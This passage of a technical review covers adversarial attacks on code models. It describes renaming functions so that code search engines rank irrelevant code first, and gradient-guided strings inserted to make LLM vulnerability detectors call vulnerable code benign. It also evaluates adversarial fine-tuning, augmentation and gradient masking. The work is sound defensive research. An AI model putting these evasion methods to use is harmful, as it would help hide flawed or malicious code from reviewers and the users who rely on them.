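Attacked functions make useful training examples because the model has trouble telling them from right answers. Before fine-tuning, CodeT5+ gave right answers an average similarity of about 0.54 and irrelevant functions about 0.21. The attack raised the average for irrelevant functions to about 0.59. With τ at 0.05 and a single irrelevant function, the loss is about 0.001 before the attack and 1.31 after it, so the model would learn almost nothing from unattacked irrelevant functions by comparison.

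The second defense, mixed fine-tuning, adds batches of ordinary training data from *CoSQA* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) to keep the model good at searching. CoSQA contains 20,604 pairs of web queries and Python functions, each judged by at least three people. People typed the queries into Microsoft's Bing, according to *Survey of Code Search Based on Deep Learning* (2023), so they resemble real searches more closely than the code comments many datasets use instead.

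The team measured robustness on a test set that shared no data with the training set. The description of the defenses omits the proportions of the mix and whether the team made new attacked functions as the model changed. If the team made these functions only once, both methods are closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training in the strict sense.

### Saved attacks and fresh attacks on the same models

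The team used two sets of saved adversarial examples, one made against the original CodeT5+ and one against OASIS. The fresh attack computed its gradients and query bonus from the fine-tuned model's own weights. The last three columns show the average change in similarity, so lower is better for the defense. Recall at five is the percentage of queries with the right answer among the top five results.

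| CodeT5+ version | MRR | Recall at five | Saved, from original CodeT5+ | Saved, from OASIS | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 | 88.0 | 39.90 | 22.25 | 39.90 |
| Mixed | 72.3 | 89.4 | 4.00 | 4.42 | 34.70 |
| Robust-only | 34.1 | 42.6 | −22.70 | −15.70 | 7.14 |

For the original model, the first saved attack and the fresh attack are the same thing, so 39.90 appears twice.

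Mixed fine-tuning gave little protection when the attack ran on the fine-tuned model itself. Similarity rose by 34.70, only 13% less than on the original model, with the same algorithm, constraints and number of rounds. On the saved examples, fine-tuning cut the effect of the first attack by 90% and that of the second by 80%, with no loss of search quality. Nearly all of this apparent robustness arose because the saved examples targeted a model that was no longer in use, so the agreement between the two attacks, though they were made on different models, does not confirm that the defense works.

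Robust-only fine-tuning resists attacks much better. A fresh attack raises similarity by 7.14, which is 82% less than on the original model. The saved attacks still overstate the model's strength, because they lower similarity on average, which suggests that attacking it backfires. This can happen only because the saved examples are fixed. An attacker with access to the new model would discard any renaming that lowered the score.

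This robustness came with much worse search results. The right answer now appears in the top five for 42.6% of queries, down from 88.0%, and few developers would use such a search engine. An encoder that ignored its input would also resist every attack, so robustness results for a search model mean little without a measure of search quality.

### Does robustness have to cost this much?

The −22.70 means that attacked functions score far below their own unedited versions on the robust-only model. The model may have learned that names resembling the query are a sign of a wrong answer, which was true of the disguised functions in its training data. Real answers often contain words from the query too, so a model that penalized those words would search badly. Mixed fine-tuning would limit this effect because it includes ordinary examples in which matching names are a good sign. The team didn't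 test this explanation.

If this is right, the fresh attack on the robust-only model was also weaker than it could have been. The attack gives a bonus to tokens that resemble the query, and those may be the tokens this model penalizes. On the original model, removing the bonus reduced the attack's effect from 38.86 to 30.93. Against the robust-only model, the bonus may steer the search in the wrong direction. An attacker who knew about the defense would try removing the bonus or reversing its sign, but the team reports only recomputing it with the new weights. The 7.14 is therefore a minimum for what an attacker can achieve.

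The attack's results on OASIS are another reason to suspect that a better search exists. The attack raised similarity by 13.68 when run directly on OASIS, but examples made on CodeT5+ and transferred to OASIS raised it by 18.15. An attack with access to the target's weights usually does better than a transferred one, so the reversal here means that the attack can miss better renamings even on a model without this defense. Nobody has reported trying examples from the mixed model on the robust-only one, or running a black-box search on either.

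Research on ordinary text search suggests that a defense needn't halve search quality. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a model that ranks web passages to resist an attacker who swaps words for synonyms. Plain adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 92.1% to 55.1% and lowered MRR on clean passages only from 38.3 to 37.4. A loss that also rewarded the model for stable rankings under attack cut the success rate to 36.1% and raised clean MRR to 38.9.

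Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, provide a closer comparison because they searched for new edits against each defended model. Their training penalizes a model only when an edited passage outscores its original:

penalty = w · [max(0, score of edited passage − score of original)]²

where w sets the strength of the defense. Once the edited passage scores no higher than the original, the penalty is zero, so the model gains nothing by pushing it further down. This avoids one incentive that robust-only fine-tuning creates.

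The embedding models kept their search quality, scoring 56.8 to 57.7 after four kinds of training with such penalties, compared with 57.0 without them. But a gradient-guided attack still moved an irrelevant passage to the top of the results every time. It needed 16.2 edits on average against the undefended model, 18.4 against a model trained on the same kind of edit, and 24.2 against one trained on a combination of methods. Training protected rerankers more. These are slower models that read the query and passage together. Training them on gradient-guided edits raised the average from 61.8 edits to 178 with no loss of quality, though the attack still succeeded 88.3% of the time.

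Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits and found that smaller budgets made models look more robust than they were. They also trained at several strengths, which shows how robustness and quality change together. The USC team tested only two recipes, and a different mix might give results between the two. Regenerating the attacked functions during training would also be worth trying. Generating 10,000 of them took about eight hours on a server with one GPU, which is practical for a model as small as CodeT5+.

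### Attacks made on the defended models

An attacker can also use a defended model to prepare attacks on other search engines. The table shows how much adversarial examples made on each version of CodeT5+ raised similarity on that version and on three other models. Nomic-embed-code is an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and Voyage-code-3 is a commercial service with secret weights. The first row comes from a separate sample of CoSQA pairs, so small differences between it and the other rows may not mean much.

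| Examples made on | Same model | OASIS | Nomic-embed-code | Voyage-code-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeT5+ | 38.86 | 18.15 | 39.25 | 27.13 |
| Mixed | 34.70 | 15.54 | 29.93 | 22.61 |
| Robust-only | 7.14 | 3.87 | 6.57 | 5.40 |

When used on the other three models, examples made on the mixed model have about 76% to 86% of the original attack's effect. Fine-tuning taught the mixed model to resist some misleading names, but the fresh attack found others that also mislead undefended models.

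An example's effect on the mixed model also predicts its effect on other models more reliably. The rank correlation between an example's effect on the model that produced it and on another model was 0.71 to 0.77 for the mixed model, compared with 0.56 to 0.60 for the original. An attacker could prepare many disguised functions, keep those that work best on the mixed model, and expect them to do well against a commercial engine.

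Examples made on the original CodeT5+ can even mislead large language models. Gemini-3.1-Pro chose the Python function that matched a description 95% of the time, but this fell to 79% when the team disguised two wrong functions in the list of candidates. The team reports no such test with examples made on the fine-tuned models.

### A change in similarity is not a change in rank

The robustness figures for the defended models all measure similarity, but a user sees only the ranking. Whether a disguised function overtakes the right answer depends on how far apart their similarity scores were to begin with. Results for four undefended models show how misleading the raw change in similarity can be. To measure the damage to rankings, the team disguised 10% of the wrong answers for each CoSQA query, using CodeT5+ to choose the names.

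| Model | Initial gap between right and irrelevant code | Change under attack | Change divided by gap | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 33.55 | 38.86 | 1.16 | 74.08 | 1.79 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.82 | 39.25 | 0.99 | 83.03 | 5.95 |
| OASIS | 21.40 | 18.15 | 0.85 | 80.57 | 5.99 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 33.60 | 27.13 | 0.81 | 87.06 | 9.52 |

The rankings produced by OASIS and Nomic-embed-code worsened equally, although OASIS is more than twice as robust when measured by the change in similarity. OASIS's scores span a narrower range, so a smaller change affects its rankings as much. Dividing the change by the initial gap orders the four models correctly.

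The team doesn't report this gap for the fine-tuned models, or their search quality under attack. If mixed fine-tuning widened the gap, a rise of 34.70 might do less harm than before. If robust-only fine-tuning narrowed it, as the poor search results suggest, a rise of 7.14 could still push a wrong answer to the top. There is strong evidence that mixed fine-tuning fails to stop the attack, but much weaker evidence that robust-only fine-tuning protects users.

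Averages also understate what a selective attacker can do. In a more realistic test on undefended models, 20 queries shared one collection of 500 functions. For each query, the team disguised 50 wrong answers and added only the most effective one. CodeT5+'s MRR fell from 79.0 to 40.8. A single decoy can at most halve a query's score, by moving the right answer from first place to second, so this drop is close to the largest that one decoy per query could cause. Recall at five fell only from 95% to 90%, since one decoy rarely pushes the right answer out of the top five. An attacker who could choose the best of 50 functions against the robust-only model might gain far more than 7.14.

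Finally, the team defended only CodeT5+ and tested the defenses only on CoSQA's Python functions. The attack's effect depends heavily on the dataset. With 10% of the wrong answers disguised, the share of queries for which OASIS ranked the right answer first fell by 68 percentage points on CoSQA but by 25 on the C++ functions in CLARC, where the initial gap was wider. Fine-tuning might work better on such data, or on a larger model that relies less on names, but no one has yet tested this with a fresh attack.

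## Vulnerability detectors trained on one rewrite and tested on another

The fresh attacks on ALERT's models and on CodeT5+ needed a search against the defended model. A cruder test can also expose a weak defense without any search, by training a detector on programs changed by one kind of edit and testing it on programs changed by another. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023; presented at USENIX Security 2024), Risse and Böhme ran this test on models that decide whether a C function contains a security flaw.

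Earlier researchers had also trained and tested on different edits, but the edits were closely related. Henkel and colleagues trained on names chosen by gradient and tested on random names, and Yang and colleagues compared two ways of renaming variables. The tables that pair training attacks with test attacks for fine-tuned models cover a wider range of edits, but their test programs all came from searches for inputs that some model gets wrong. Risse and Böhme wanted to know whether the benefit of training on renamed parameters, for example, would remain when the test programs had added comments that nobody had optimized to fool a model.

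### Three averages from one grid of scores

Their method, Algorithm 1, starts from a training set, a test set and a list of semantics-preserving transformations. It trains one detector on the original training data and one more for each transformation, with that transformation applied to every training function. It then scores these detectors on rewritten versions of the test set.

Write S(a, b) for the score of a detector trained on version a of the training data and tested on version b of the test data, where 0 stands for the original version. The three outputs are

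output 1 = average over k of [S(0, k) − S(0, 0)]

output 2 = average over k of [S(k, k) − S(0, 0)]

output 3 = average over all pairs with k ≠ j of [S(k, j) − S(0, 0)]

Output 1 is the change in score when only the test programs are rewritten. Output 2 is the change when the training and test programs undergo the same rewrite, and output 3 is the change when they undergo different ones. Here is an invented example with two transformations, showing accuracy in percent:

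| Training data | Original tests | Tests with renamed parameters | Tests with an added comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 66 | 64 |
| Renamed parameters | | 69 | 63 |
| Added comment | | 65 | 68 |

The ordinary detector loses 4 points to renaming and 6 to comments, so output 1 is −5. With matching training, the losses are 1 and 2 points, so output 2 is −1.5. Matching training therefore restores 3.5 of the 5 lost points, or 70%. With mismatched training, the losses are 7 and 5 points, so output 3 is −6. That loss is 20% larger than the ordinary detector's, so the detector would have done better without the extra training.

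Two cells are empty because none of the three outputs uses an augmented detector's score on the original programs. So Output 3 can't separate the harm from an unfamiliar rewrite from a general drop in accuracy caused by the training. Such a drop is plausible because Algorithm 1 rewrites the whole training set, so the detector never sees an original function during training. Yang and colleagues kept the original programs when they fine-tuned on adversarial examples, which might reduce the drop.

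### Matched and mismatched rewrites

Risse and Böhme tested six detectors built on pre-trained language models: UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. They used two datasets, CodeXGLUE, which has about 26,400 C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, and VulDeePecker, which has C and C++ samples that mostly concern buffer and resource errors. They measured accuracy on CodeXGLUE and F1 on VulDeePecker, where vulnerable code is rarer.

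Ten of the eleven transformations are fixed edits. They rename the parameters, rename the function, reorder the parameters, move the body into a separate function, add a comment, remove all comments, add whitespace, add code that never runs, add a call to an extra function, or paste code from the training set into a comment. The eleventh picks one of these ten at random for each function. So each detector needed 12 trained versions per dataset, and output 3 is an average over the 110 pairs in which the training and testing transformations differ.

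The average results, in points out of 100, were:

| Dataset | Original score | Only tests rewritten | Same rewrite in training | Different rewrite in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE (accuracy) | 65.7 | −2.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 |
| VulDeePecker (F1) | 87.2 | −4.3 | −0.8 | −5.9 |

Training on the same rewrite used in testing restored an average of 69.0% of the lost performance on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different rewrite increased the loss by an average of 30.2% and 77.5%. These percentages are relative to the loss when only the test programs are rewritten, not to accuracy or F1. UniXcoder, for example, lost 4.3 points of accuracy on CodeXGLUE with ordinary training and 5.0 after training on a different rewrite, a 16% larger loss. Risse and Böhme calculated this percentage for each of the six detectors and averaged the results.

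On CodeXGLUE, the further 30.2% amounts to 0.7 points of accuracy, or about 19 of the 2,700 test functions. The effect is small, but it went in the same direction for all six detectors. The detectors also had little accuracy to lose. In the dataset, 54.4% of the functions are labeled safe, so a detector that labeled every function safe would score about 54%.

The 77.5% figure is high largely because some detectors had lost very little to begin with. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker, for example, more than tripled, but only from 0.6 points to 2.0. Mismatched training slightly helped GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, which had lost the most. The average loss across detectors rose by 37%, from 4.3 points to 5.9.

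There is therefore strong evidence that training on a mismatched rewrite doesn't help, but mixed evidence that it does harm. With ordinary training, GraphCodeBERT lost 9.3 points of F1 on VulDeePecker. Training on the matching rewrite restored 8.7 of those points, while training on a different one restored 0.2. An evaluator who used the same rewrite for training and testing would conclude that augmentation had almost solved the problem. Changing only the kind of rewrite removes nearly all of the gain and requires no optimizer, gradients or model queries.

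The true gap may be wider, because some pairs counted as mismatched are partial matches. These include training on ordinary comments and testing on comments that contain code, and training on the random mixture and testing on one of its components.

### Training on a mixture

A developer who doesn't know which rewrite to expect could train on many. Risse and Böhme tried this on CodeXGLUE by leaving out one of the ten fixed rewrites at a time. They rewrote each training function with a random choice from the other nine and tested the detector on the one left out. For all six detectors, accuracy was higher than after training on a single different rewrite but lower than after training on the rewrite used in the test.

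Some of that recovery probably comes from training on rewrites similar to the one left out. For example, when the test programs have code pasted into comments, the training mixture still includes programs with ordinary comments added. Risse and Böhme expected an improvement for this reason. Leaving out every rewrite that changes comments would be a harder test of whether training on varied rewrites teaches a detector to ignore irrelevant changes in general.

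### Detectors that ignore the vulnerability

A detector could also do well on Algorithm 1 by ignoring most of the function. Risse and Böhme check for this in their other test, which pairs each vulnerable function in CodeXGLUE with its developers' later patched version. The patch changes the right answer, so a detector that gives both versions the same answer scores 50%.

The six detectors averaged 43.4% accuracy, and the best reached 52.7%. An average below 50% means that when the detectors gave the two versions different answers, they more often flagged the safe version than the vulnerable one. Training on such pairs raised average accuracy on them to 59.8%, but those detectors scored only 55.9% on the standard test set.

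Label errors limit all these results. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions that CodeXGLUE labels vulnerable and found that 68 were vulnerable, 23 were not, and 9 were still unclear after ten minutes' work. They expect comparisons between rewritten and original code to hold anyway, since the same labels apply to both. The task itself may also be badly posed. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found that nine in ten recent papers have a model judge one function in isolation, although a security researcher would often want to see how the rest of the program calls it.

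### Why a blind rewrite is weaker than an attack

Algorithm 1 chooses its edits without using the model. In Risse and Böhme's tests, renaming a function or its parameters lowered the detectors' accuracy by about one point or less. ALERT's search for harmful variable names flipped more than half of a CodeBERT detector's correct predictions on functions from the same two projects. The experiments change different kinds of names, but a gap that large suggests random renaming misses most of the damage renaming can do.

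Algorithm 1 also averages results across rewrites, while an attacker would choose the one that most hurts the detector on each program. The averages give equal weight to adding whitespace, which barely affected any detector, and adding a call to an extra function, which lowered scores by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the detector.

A fall in accuracy is also a net figure. If a rewrite changes 10% of the predictions from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points. An attacker would use the rewrite only on the first group of programs, so robust accuracy would fall by 10 points.

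Algorithm 1 makes one change at a time, but the effects of several changes can add up. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol searching for vulnerabilities. Its success rate averaged 34.4% when they applied three refactorings separately, and was 20.0% when they applied all three together.

Despite these limits, later papers have used fixed rewrites to check robustness. *LLMxCPG* (2025) uses four, one from each of Risse and Böhme's categories, and *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) makes seven variants of each test program. The result can depend on the choice of rewrites. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), four rewrites of conditions and loops lowered UniXcoder's performance by an average of only 0.1%. By contrast, in Risse and Böhme's tests, which used other rewrites and other data, UniXcoder lost more accuracy on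 CodeXGLUE than any other detector.

The kind of rewrite also matters for frontier agents. The pattern that Zhu and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol held on average across nine combinations of model and agent software. Standard edits lowered the average success rate from 32.8% to 26.9%, and realistic refactorings lowered it to 19.1%. Testing with only the standard edits would have missed more than half of that drop.

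### Complete resistance

Language models now also detect vulnerabilities in code review. In *Semantics-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) combined several kinds of edit with an optimized attack on such detectors. All 5,000 of their test functions are vulnerable, and an attack succeeds if the detector flags the original function but classifies the edited one as benign.

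The five attacks each insert a short string in a different place: a variable name, a comment, a disabled preprocessor block, an unused macro, or a branch that can never run. A gradient-guided search optimizes each string on ten functions, and the same string then goes into every test function. All the edited functions in a sample of 1,434 still compiled, except 9.1% of those with a changed variable name, which Sun and colleagues count as failed attacks.

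They summarize the results with a measure called complete resistance:

complete resistance = flagged functions that no tested attack flips / all flagged functions

This is the worst-case row of the ten-program example, restricted to vulnerable functions that the detector flagged before the attack. The table compares it with the success rates of the single attacks, in percent.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Llama3.1-8B | CodeAstra |
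|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 31.09 | 10.62 | 43.49 | 85.41 |
| Comment | 65.48 | 18.34 | 42.01 | 63.06 |
| Disabled block | 71.61 | 28.14 | 99.03 | 16.62 |
| Unused macro | 42.35 | 21.57 | 65.46 | 98.87 |
| Branch that never runs | 19.09 | 17.58 | 86.66 | 97.51 |
| At least one of the five | 87.00 | 44.04 | 99.87 | 99.88 |
| Complete resistance | 13.00 | 55.96 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o with five attacks. About 69% of its detections survived the variable-name attack, 28% survived the strongest single attack, and 13% survived all five, so testing with any one attack would have overstated the model's robustness. CodeAstra, a model fine-tuned for vulnerability detection, flagged 3,454 functions, and only four of those detections survived.

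Complete resistance can't be calculated from the attacks' individual success rates, because it depends on how much the attacks overlap in the functions they flip. Given GPT-5-mini's five rates, its complete resistance could be anywhere from 3.75%, if no two attacks flipped the same function, to 71.86%, if the strongest attack flipped every function that the others did.

GPT-5-mini did much better than the other models. Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that models with clean accuracy above 70% keep fewer than 13% of their detections, but GPT-5-mini detected the most vulnerabilities (73.62%) and kept 56% of those detections.

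The figure for GPT-5-mini is also the least certain. Sun and colleagues couldn't compute gradients for the two OpenAI models, so they reused strings optimized on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which is a static attack by the definitions used here. On a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the reused variable name flipped 26.94% of detections, while a name optimized on the model itself flipped 92.6%. For CodeAstra, the rates were 4.72% and 85.41%. GPT-5-mini may therefore be more robust than the other models, or strings from Qwen may transfer badly to it.

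But optimizing on the target didn't always help. With the disabled block, the reused string flipped 42.59% of CodeAstra's detections, while the string optimized on CodeAstra flipped 16.62%. As with OASIS in code search, the direct search missed an option that a transferred attack found. When Sun and colleagues optimized strings on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the search for comments stalled early and its loss stayed high for about 400 steps, while the loss for variable names fell steadily.

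Complete resistance also counts only vulnerable functions and ignores false alarms, so a model that called every function vulnerable would score 100%. CodeAstra flagged 69.08% of the vulnerable functions, but also 70.0% of a separate set of 500 benign ones. On this evidence, it couldn't tell the two apart even before the attack.

### The one detector with robustness training

None of the detectors in the main tests had robustness training. CodeAstra's fine-tuning was for finding vulnerabilities, not for withstanding edits. Sun and colleagues tried adversarial fine-tuning on only one model, Llama3.1-8B. They trained it on vulnerable functions edited in all five ways, together with unedited vulnerable functions and 500 benign ones. They then optimized new strings against the fine-tuned model and tested it on functions it hadn't seen in training. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

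| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 43.49 | 89.56 |
| Comment | 42.01 | 0.16 |
| Disabled block | 99.03 | 0.00 |
| Unused macro | 65.46 | 16.91 |
| Branch that never runs | 86.66 | 68.20 |
| At least one of the five | 99.87 | 96.12 |

The average success rate of the five attacks fell from 67% to 35%, but complete resistance rose only from 0.13% to 3.88% because an attacker can switch to changing variable names. The model also flagged fewer of the unedited vulnerable functions, 24.72% instead of 31.04%.

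In training, every function with an inserted string was vulnerable, and the text around the string followed a fixed template. The model may have learned to treat that template as a sign of a vulnerability instead of learning to ignore comments and disabled blocks, which could also explain the near-zero rates for them. Sun and colleagues suspect a similar over-correction toward "vulnerable" on inputs that look adversarial. Putting the same text into benign functions would show whether the fine-tuned model flags those too, but Sun and colleagues report that test only for the original models.

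The training also covered variable names, so a missing kind of edit can't explain why that attack became twice as successful. In Risse and Böhme's experiments, training on the same rewrite used in testing usually recovered most of the lost performance, but they didn't change their test edits after training. Sun and colleagues searched again after training and found a new name that worked better than the old one.

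## When a model's confidence hides its adversarial examples

In the vulnerability tests, a string optimized on another model sometimes did more damage than one optimized on the target, so the direct search must have missed a stronger string. Gradient masking makes this much more common, because it hides the signal that guides the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) notes that a defender can cause gradient masking unintentionally. The concept comes from work on images, but the problem also affects black-box attacks on code, which use confidence scores in place of gradients. Yang and colleagues compare ALERT's confidence-based measure of a variable's importance to a gradient.

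### How the signal disappears

A classifier gives each label a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two labels, the model's confidence in the right one depends only on the margin m, which is the right label's logit minus the wrong label's:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose a program starts with a margin of 3. Renaming one variable cuts the margin to 2, and renaming a second cuts it to −0.5, which makes the prediction wrong. Now suppose the developer divides all the logits by 0.05 before the softmax.

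| Program | Margin | Confidence | Margin after dividing by 0.05 | Confidence in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.953 | 60 | 1 |
| One variable renamed | 2 | 0.881 | 40 | 1 |
| Both variables renamed | −0.5 | 0.378 | −10 | 0.00005 |

Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which is larger, so both versions of the model make the same predictions and have the same adversarial examples. But an attacker who watches the rescaled model's confidence sees no effect from the first renaming. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so confidence rounds to 1 whenever the margin is above about 17. Using 64-bit arithmetic would raise that limit only to about 37, which isn't enough here. As *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) points out, an attacker can't tell successive versions of an input apart once their confidence has rounded to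 1.

If two variables each have 50 candidate names, a greedy search with access to the margin needs about 100 queries. It tries 50 names for one variable, keeps the best, and tries 50 for the other. A search that can't determine which first renaming helped may have to try up to 2,500 pairs. The signal returns once the original margin falls below about 0.87, but the search has to reach that point by chance.

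The acceptance ratio in Metropolis-Hastings sampling, (1 − p′) / (1 − p), becomes 0/0 when both confidences round to 1. Exact arithmetic wouldn't fully restore the search, because the rescaling also makes backward steps much less likely to be accepted. A backward step that raises the margin from 2 to 3 has a 40% chance of acceptance in the original model, but only about a two-in-a-billion chance after the rescaling.

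*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), a study of confidence scores in code models, notes that a strictly increasing rescaling of a score leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, except for ties and limits of numerical precision. Rescaling therefore hinders an attacker who relies on that ranking only in these exceptional cases.

### Text classifiers that looked three times as robust

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Their main experiments used DeBERTa, a language model similar in size to CodeBERT, fine-tuned to decide whether a movie review is positive. They attacked it with four standard methods, including TextFooler, which replaces words with others of similar meaning, and DeepWordBug, which makes small spelling changes.

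One test used the ordinary fine-tuned model with only its logits rescaled. Rescaling raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% and changed no predictions, yet accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. The true robust accuracy can't have changed, and every adversarial review found against the ordinary model also fools the rescaled one, so the 54.35% is at least 36 points too high. On AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, the same rescaling raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%, not far below the 93.75% the model scored without an attack.

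TextFooler begins by ranking the words of a review by their importance to the prediction. Raina and colleagues compared its rankings on the ordinary and rescaled models. The rankings would be identical if the attack could measure the margins, but their average rank correlation was only 0.29, so the attack often targeted the wrong words.

The same thing happened by accident during training when Raina and colleagues adapted DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image classification. The resulting models had almost 100% confidence. They traced this to gradient normalization, a step that rescales every update of the weights to the same length. A plausible reason is that updates normally shrink as a model fits its training data, while normalized updates keep pushing the logits apart. Adding this step to ordinary training, without any adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler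 from 17.82% to 47.22%. Gradient clipping, a more common step that shortens only the largest updates, left confidence at normal levels.

*SOAR* (2020) reports a similar unintended effect with images. Some versions of its training method raised the models' confidence to nearly 100%, which made gradient attacks fail, but black-box attacks still succeeded.

### Choosing a new temperature for the attack

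An attacker with access to the logits can undo the rescaling by dividing the logits by a chosen number, called a temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The attacker searches for adversarial examples on the adjusted model and then submits them to the original model. This attack is adaptive even though the search algorithm stays the same.

Raina and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the temperature. Temperature calibration picks the value that makes the model's probabilities best fit a set of labeled examples, by minimizing the average of −log(probability of the right label). It needs only the model's outputs on ordinary text, not attacks. The optimized temperature attack picks the value at which an attack lowers accuracy the most. To find it, they ran DeepWordBug on validation data at different temperatures. Accuracy under attack is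 roughly a U-shaped function of temperature, so a standard one-dimensional search can find the minimum.

The table shows accuracy on movie reviews under two of the four attacks, in percent.

| Model | TextFooler, unadjusted | Calibrated | Optimized | DeepWordBug, unadjusted | Calibrated | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82 | 17.80 | – | 20.11 | 20.05 | – |
| Logits scaled up | 54.35 | 17.82 | 17.82 | 65.60 | 21.64 | 21.06 |
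| Logits scaled down | 20.98 | 21.89 | 17.82 | 32.18 | 31.52 | 21.98 |
| Ordinary, gradient normalization | 47.22 | 18.79 | – | 59.10 | 21.11 | – |
| DDi-AT | 56.54 | 18.36 | 18.88 | 66.73 | 22.89 | 22.28 |

Calibration removed nearly all of the overconfident models' apparent robustness. It had almost no effect on the model with scaled-down logits, whose confidence was always within 0.001 percentage points of 50%. That confidence barely changed after calibration, so the search for a good temperature had failed. The optimized attack reduced this model's apparent robustness to the ordinary model's level too.

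DDi-AT shows how masking can lead a developer to choose the wrong defense. The method searches for each training example in a number of steps, and Raina and colleagues varied that number. These are the accuracies under PWWS, another word-replacement attack:

| Search steps in DDi-AT training | Unadjusted | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.07 | 23.08 |
| 5 | 55.53 | 31.08 |
| 7 | 40.06 | 31.21 |

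The three-step model is the worst, although it looks best by a wide margin without calibration. The extra search during training did improve robustness, but the improvement didn't show up under the masked attack. Results varied a lot between training runs, especially before calibration, but the reversal is too large to ignore.

Some gains from adversarial training remained after calibration. Four common kinds, used without gradient normalization, kept almost exactly the same accuracy. Under PWWS, they scored 23.5% to 26.7%, compared with 20.5% for the ordinary model. The largest remaining gain, from 20% to 37% under DeepWordBug, was in a model trained on examples generated by DeepWordBug.

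Raina and colleagues also propose a defense: train the model at a high temperature, then use it at a temperature of 1. This pushes the logits further apart, which could easily cause masking, so they calibrated the models before attacking them. On movie reviews, accuracy after calibration rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS, while accuracy on unedited reviews fell by one point. On a set of tweets labeled by emotion, the gains for ordinary training were under two points. These results show that the defense does more than the simplest kind of masking. But the published scores use calibration, not the stronger optimized temperature, so a better-adapted attack might reduce the gains.

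### A text attack that masking barely slowed

An earlier study seems to show the opposite. In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) found that defensive distillation, which is known to mask gradients in image classifiers, hardly affected a text attack.

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same size. The developer trains the first, records the probabilities it gives to each label at a high temperature, and trains the second to reproduce them at the same temperature. In use, the second network runs at a temperature of 1. In the original tests on images of handwritten digits, the attack success rate fell from 91% without a raised temperature to 0.5% at a temperature of 100.

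In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why defensive distillation had blocked earlier gradient-based attacks. Training at a temperature of 100 raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. When the model then ran at a temperature of 1, most of the probabilities of wrong labels were so small that they rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradients did too. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the logits, succeeded every time.

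Soll and colleagues applied distillation to small networks that sorted news articles by topic or Amazon movie reviews by rating. Their attack deletes, inserts or replaces words, using synonyms, common typos and words that occur in only one class of the training data. For example, inserting the word "Yukos" into a report about an Olympic basketball game changed the topic from sports to world news. The attack succeeded on 98% of texts without distillation and on 96% to 98% with it, at all four temperatures they tried. Distillation raised the average number of words the attack changed from 3.5 to around 4 for news and from about 15 to between 17 and 19 for reviews. It also lowered clean accuracy on reviews from 88.5% to 82.5% or less.

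Soll and colleagues suggest that their attack escaped masking because it uses the gradient only to decide which words to change first. It never adds the gradient to the input, as image attacks do, so the gradient's size hardly matters. The mathematics supports them. With two labels and confidence p, the gradient of the confidence with respect to any part of the input is

p(1 − p) · (gradient of the margin)

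As the model becomes more confident, p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero, but it shrinks by the same factor for every word, so the order of the words stays the same. The order is lost only when the gradients themselves round to zero. Full 32-bit precision can represent numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸, so the gradients can become very small before that happens. Instead of using this gradient, TextFooler and PWWS remove or hide a word, measure the confidence again and subtract. When both confidences are close to 1, their difference rounds to zero much sooner than the gradient does.

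A poor ranking also affects the attacks differently. The attack used by Soll and colleagues changes words one at a time, and can change dozens in a long review. If it starts with the wrong words, it mostly needs more changes, which fits the higher averages. TextFooler uses confidence to choose replacements as well as to rank words. When none of the candidates for a word changes the label, it keeps the one that lowers confidence most, and that choice is close to random when confidence barely changes. It also accepts only replacements similar in meaning to the original, so it has fewer ways to recover from a poor ranking.

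The two findings are therefore compatible. Masking the signal greatly weakens an attack that needs it at every step, but has little effect on one that needs only a rough order and can keep editing. However, Soll and colleagues don't report how confident their distilled networks became, so the signal may simply have been less masked in their networks than in those of Raina and colleagues.

### Which attacks on code could fail this way

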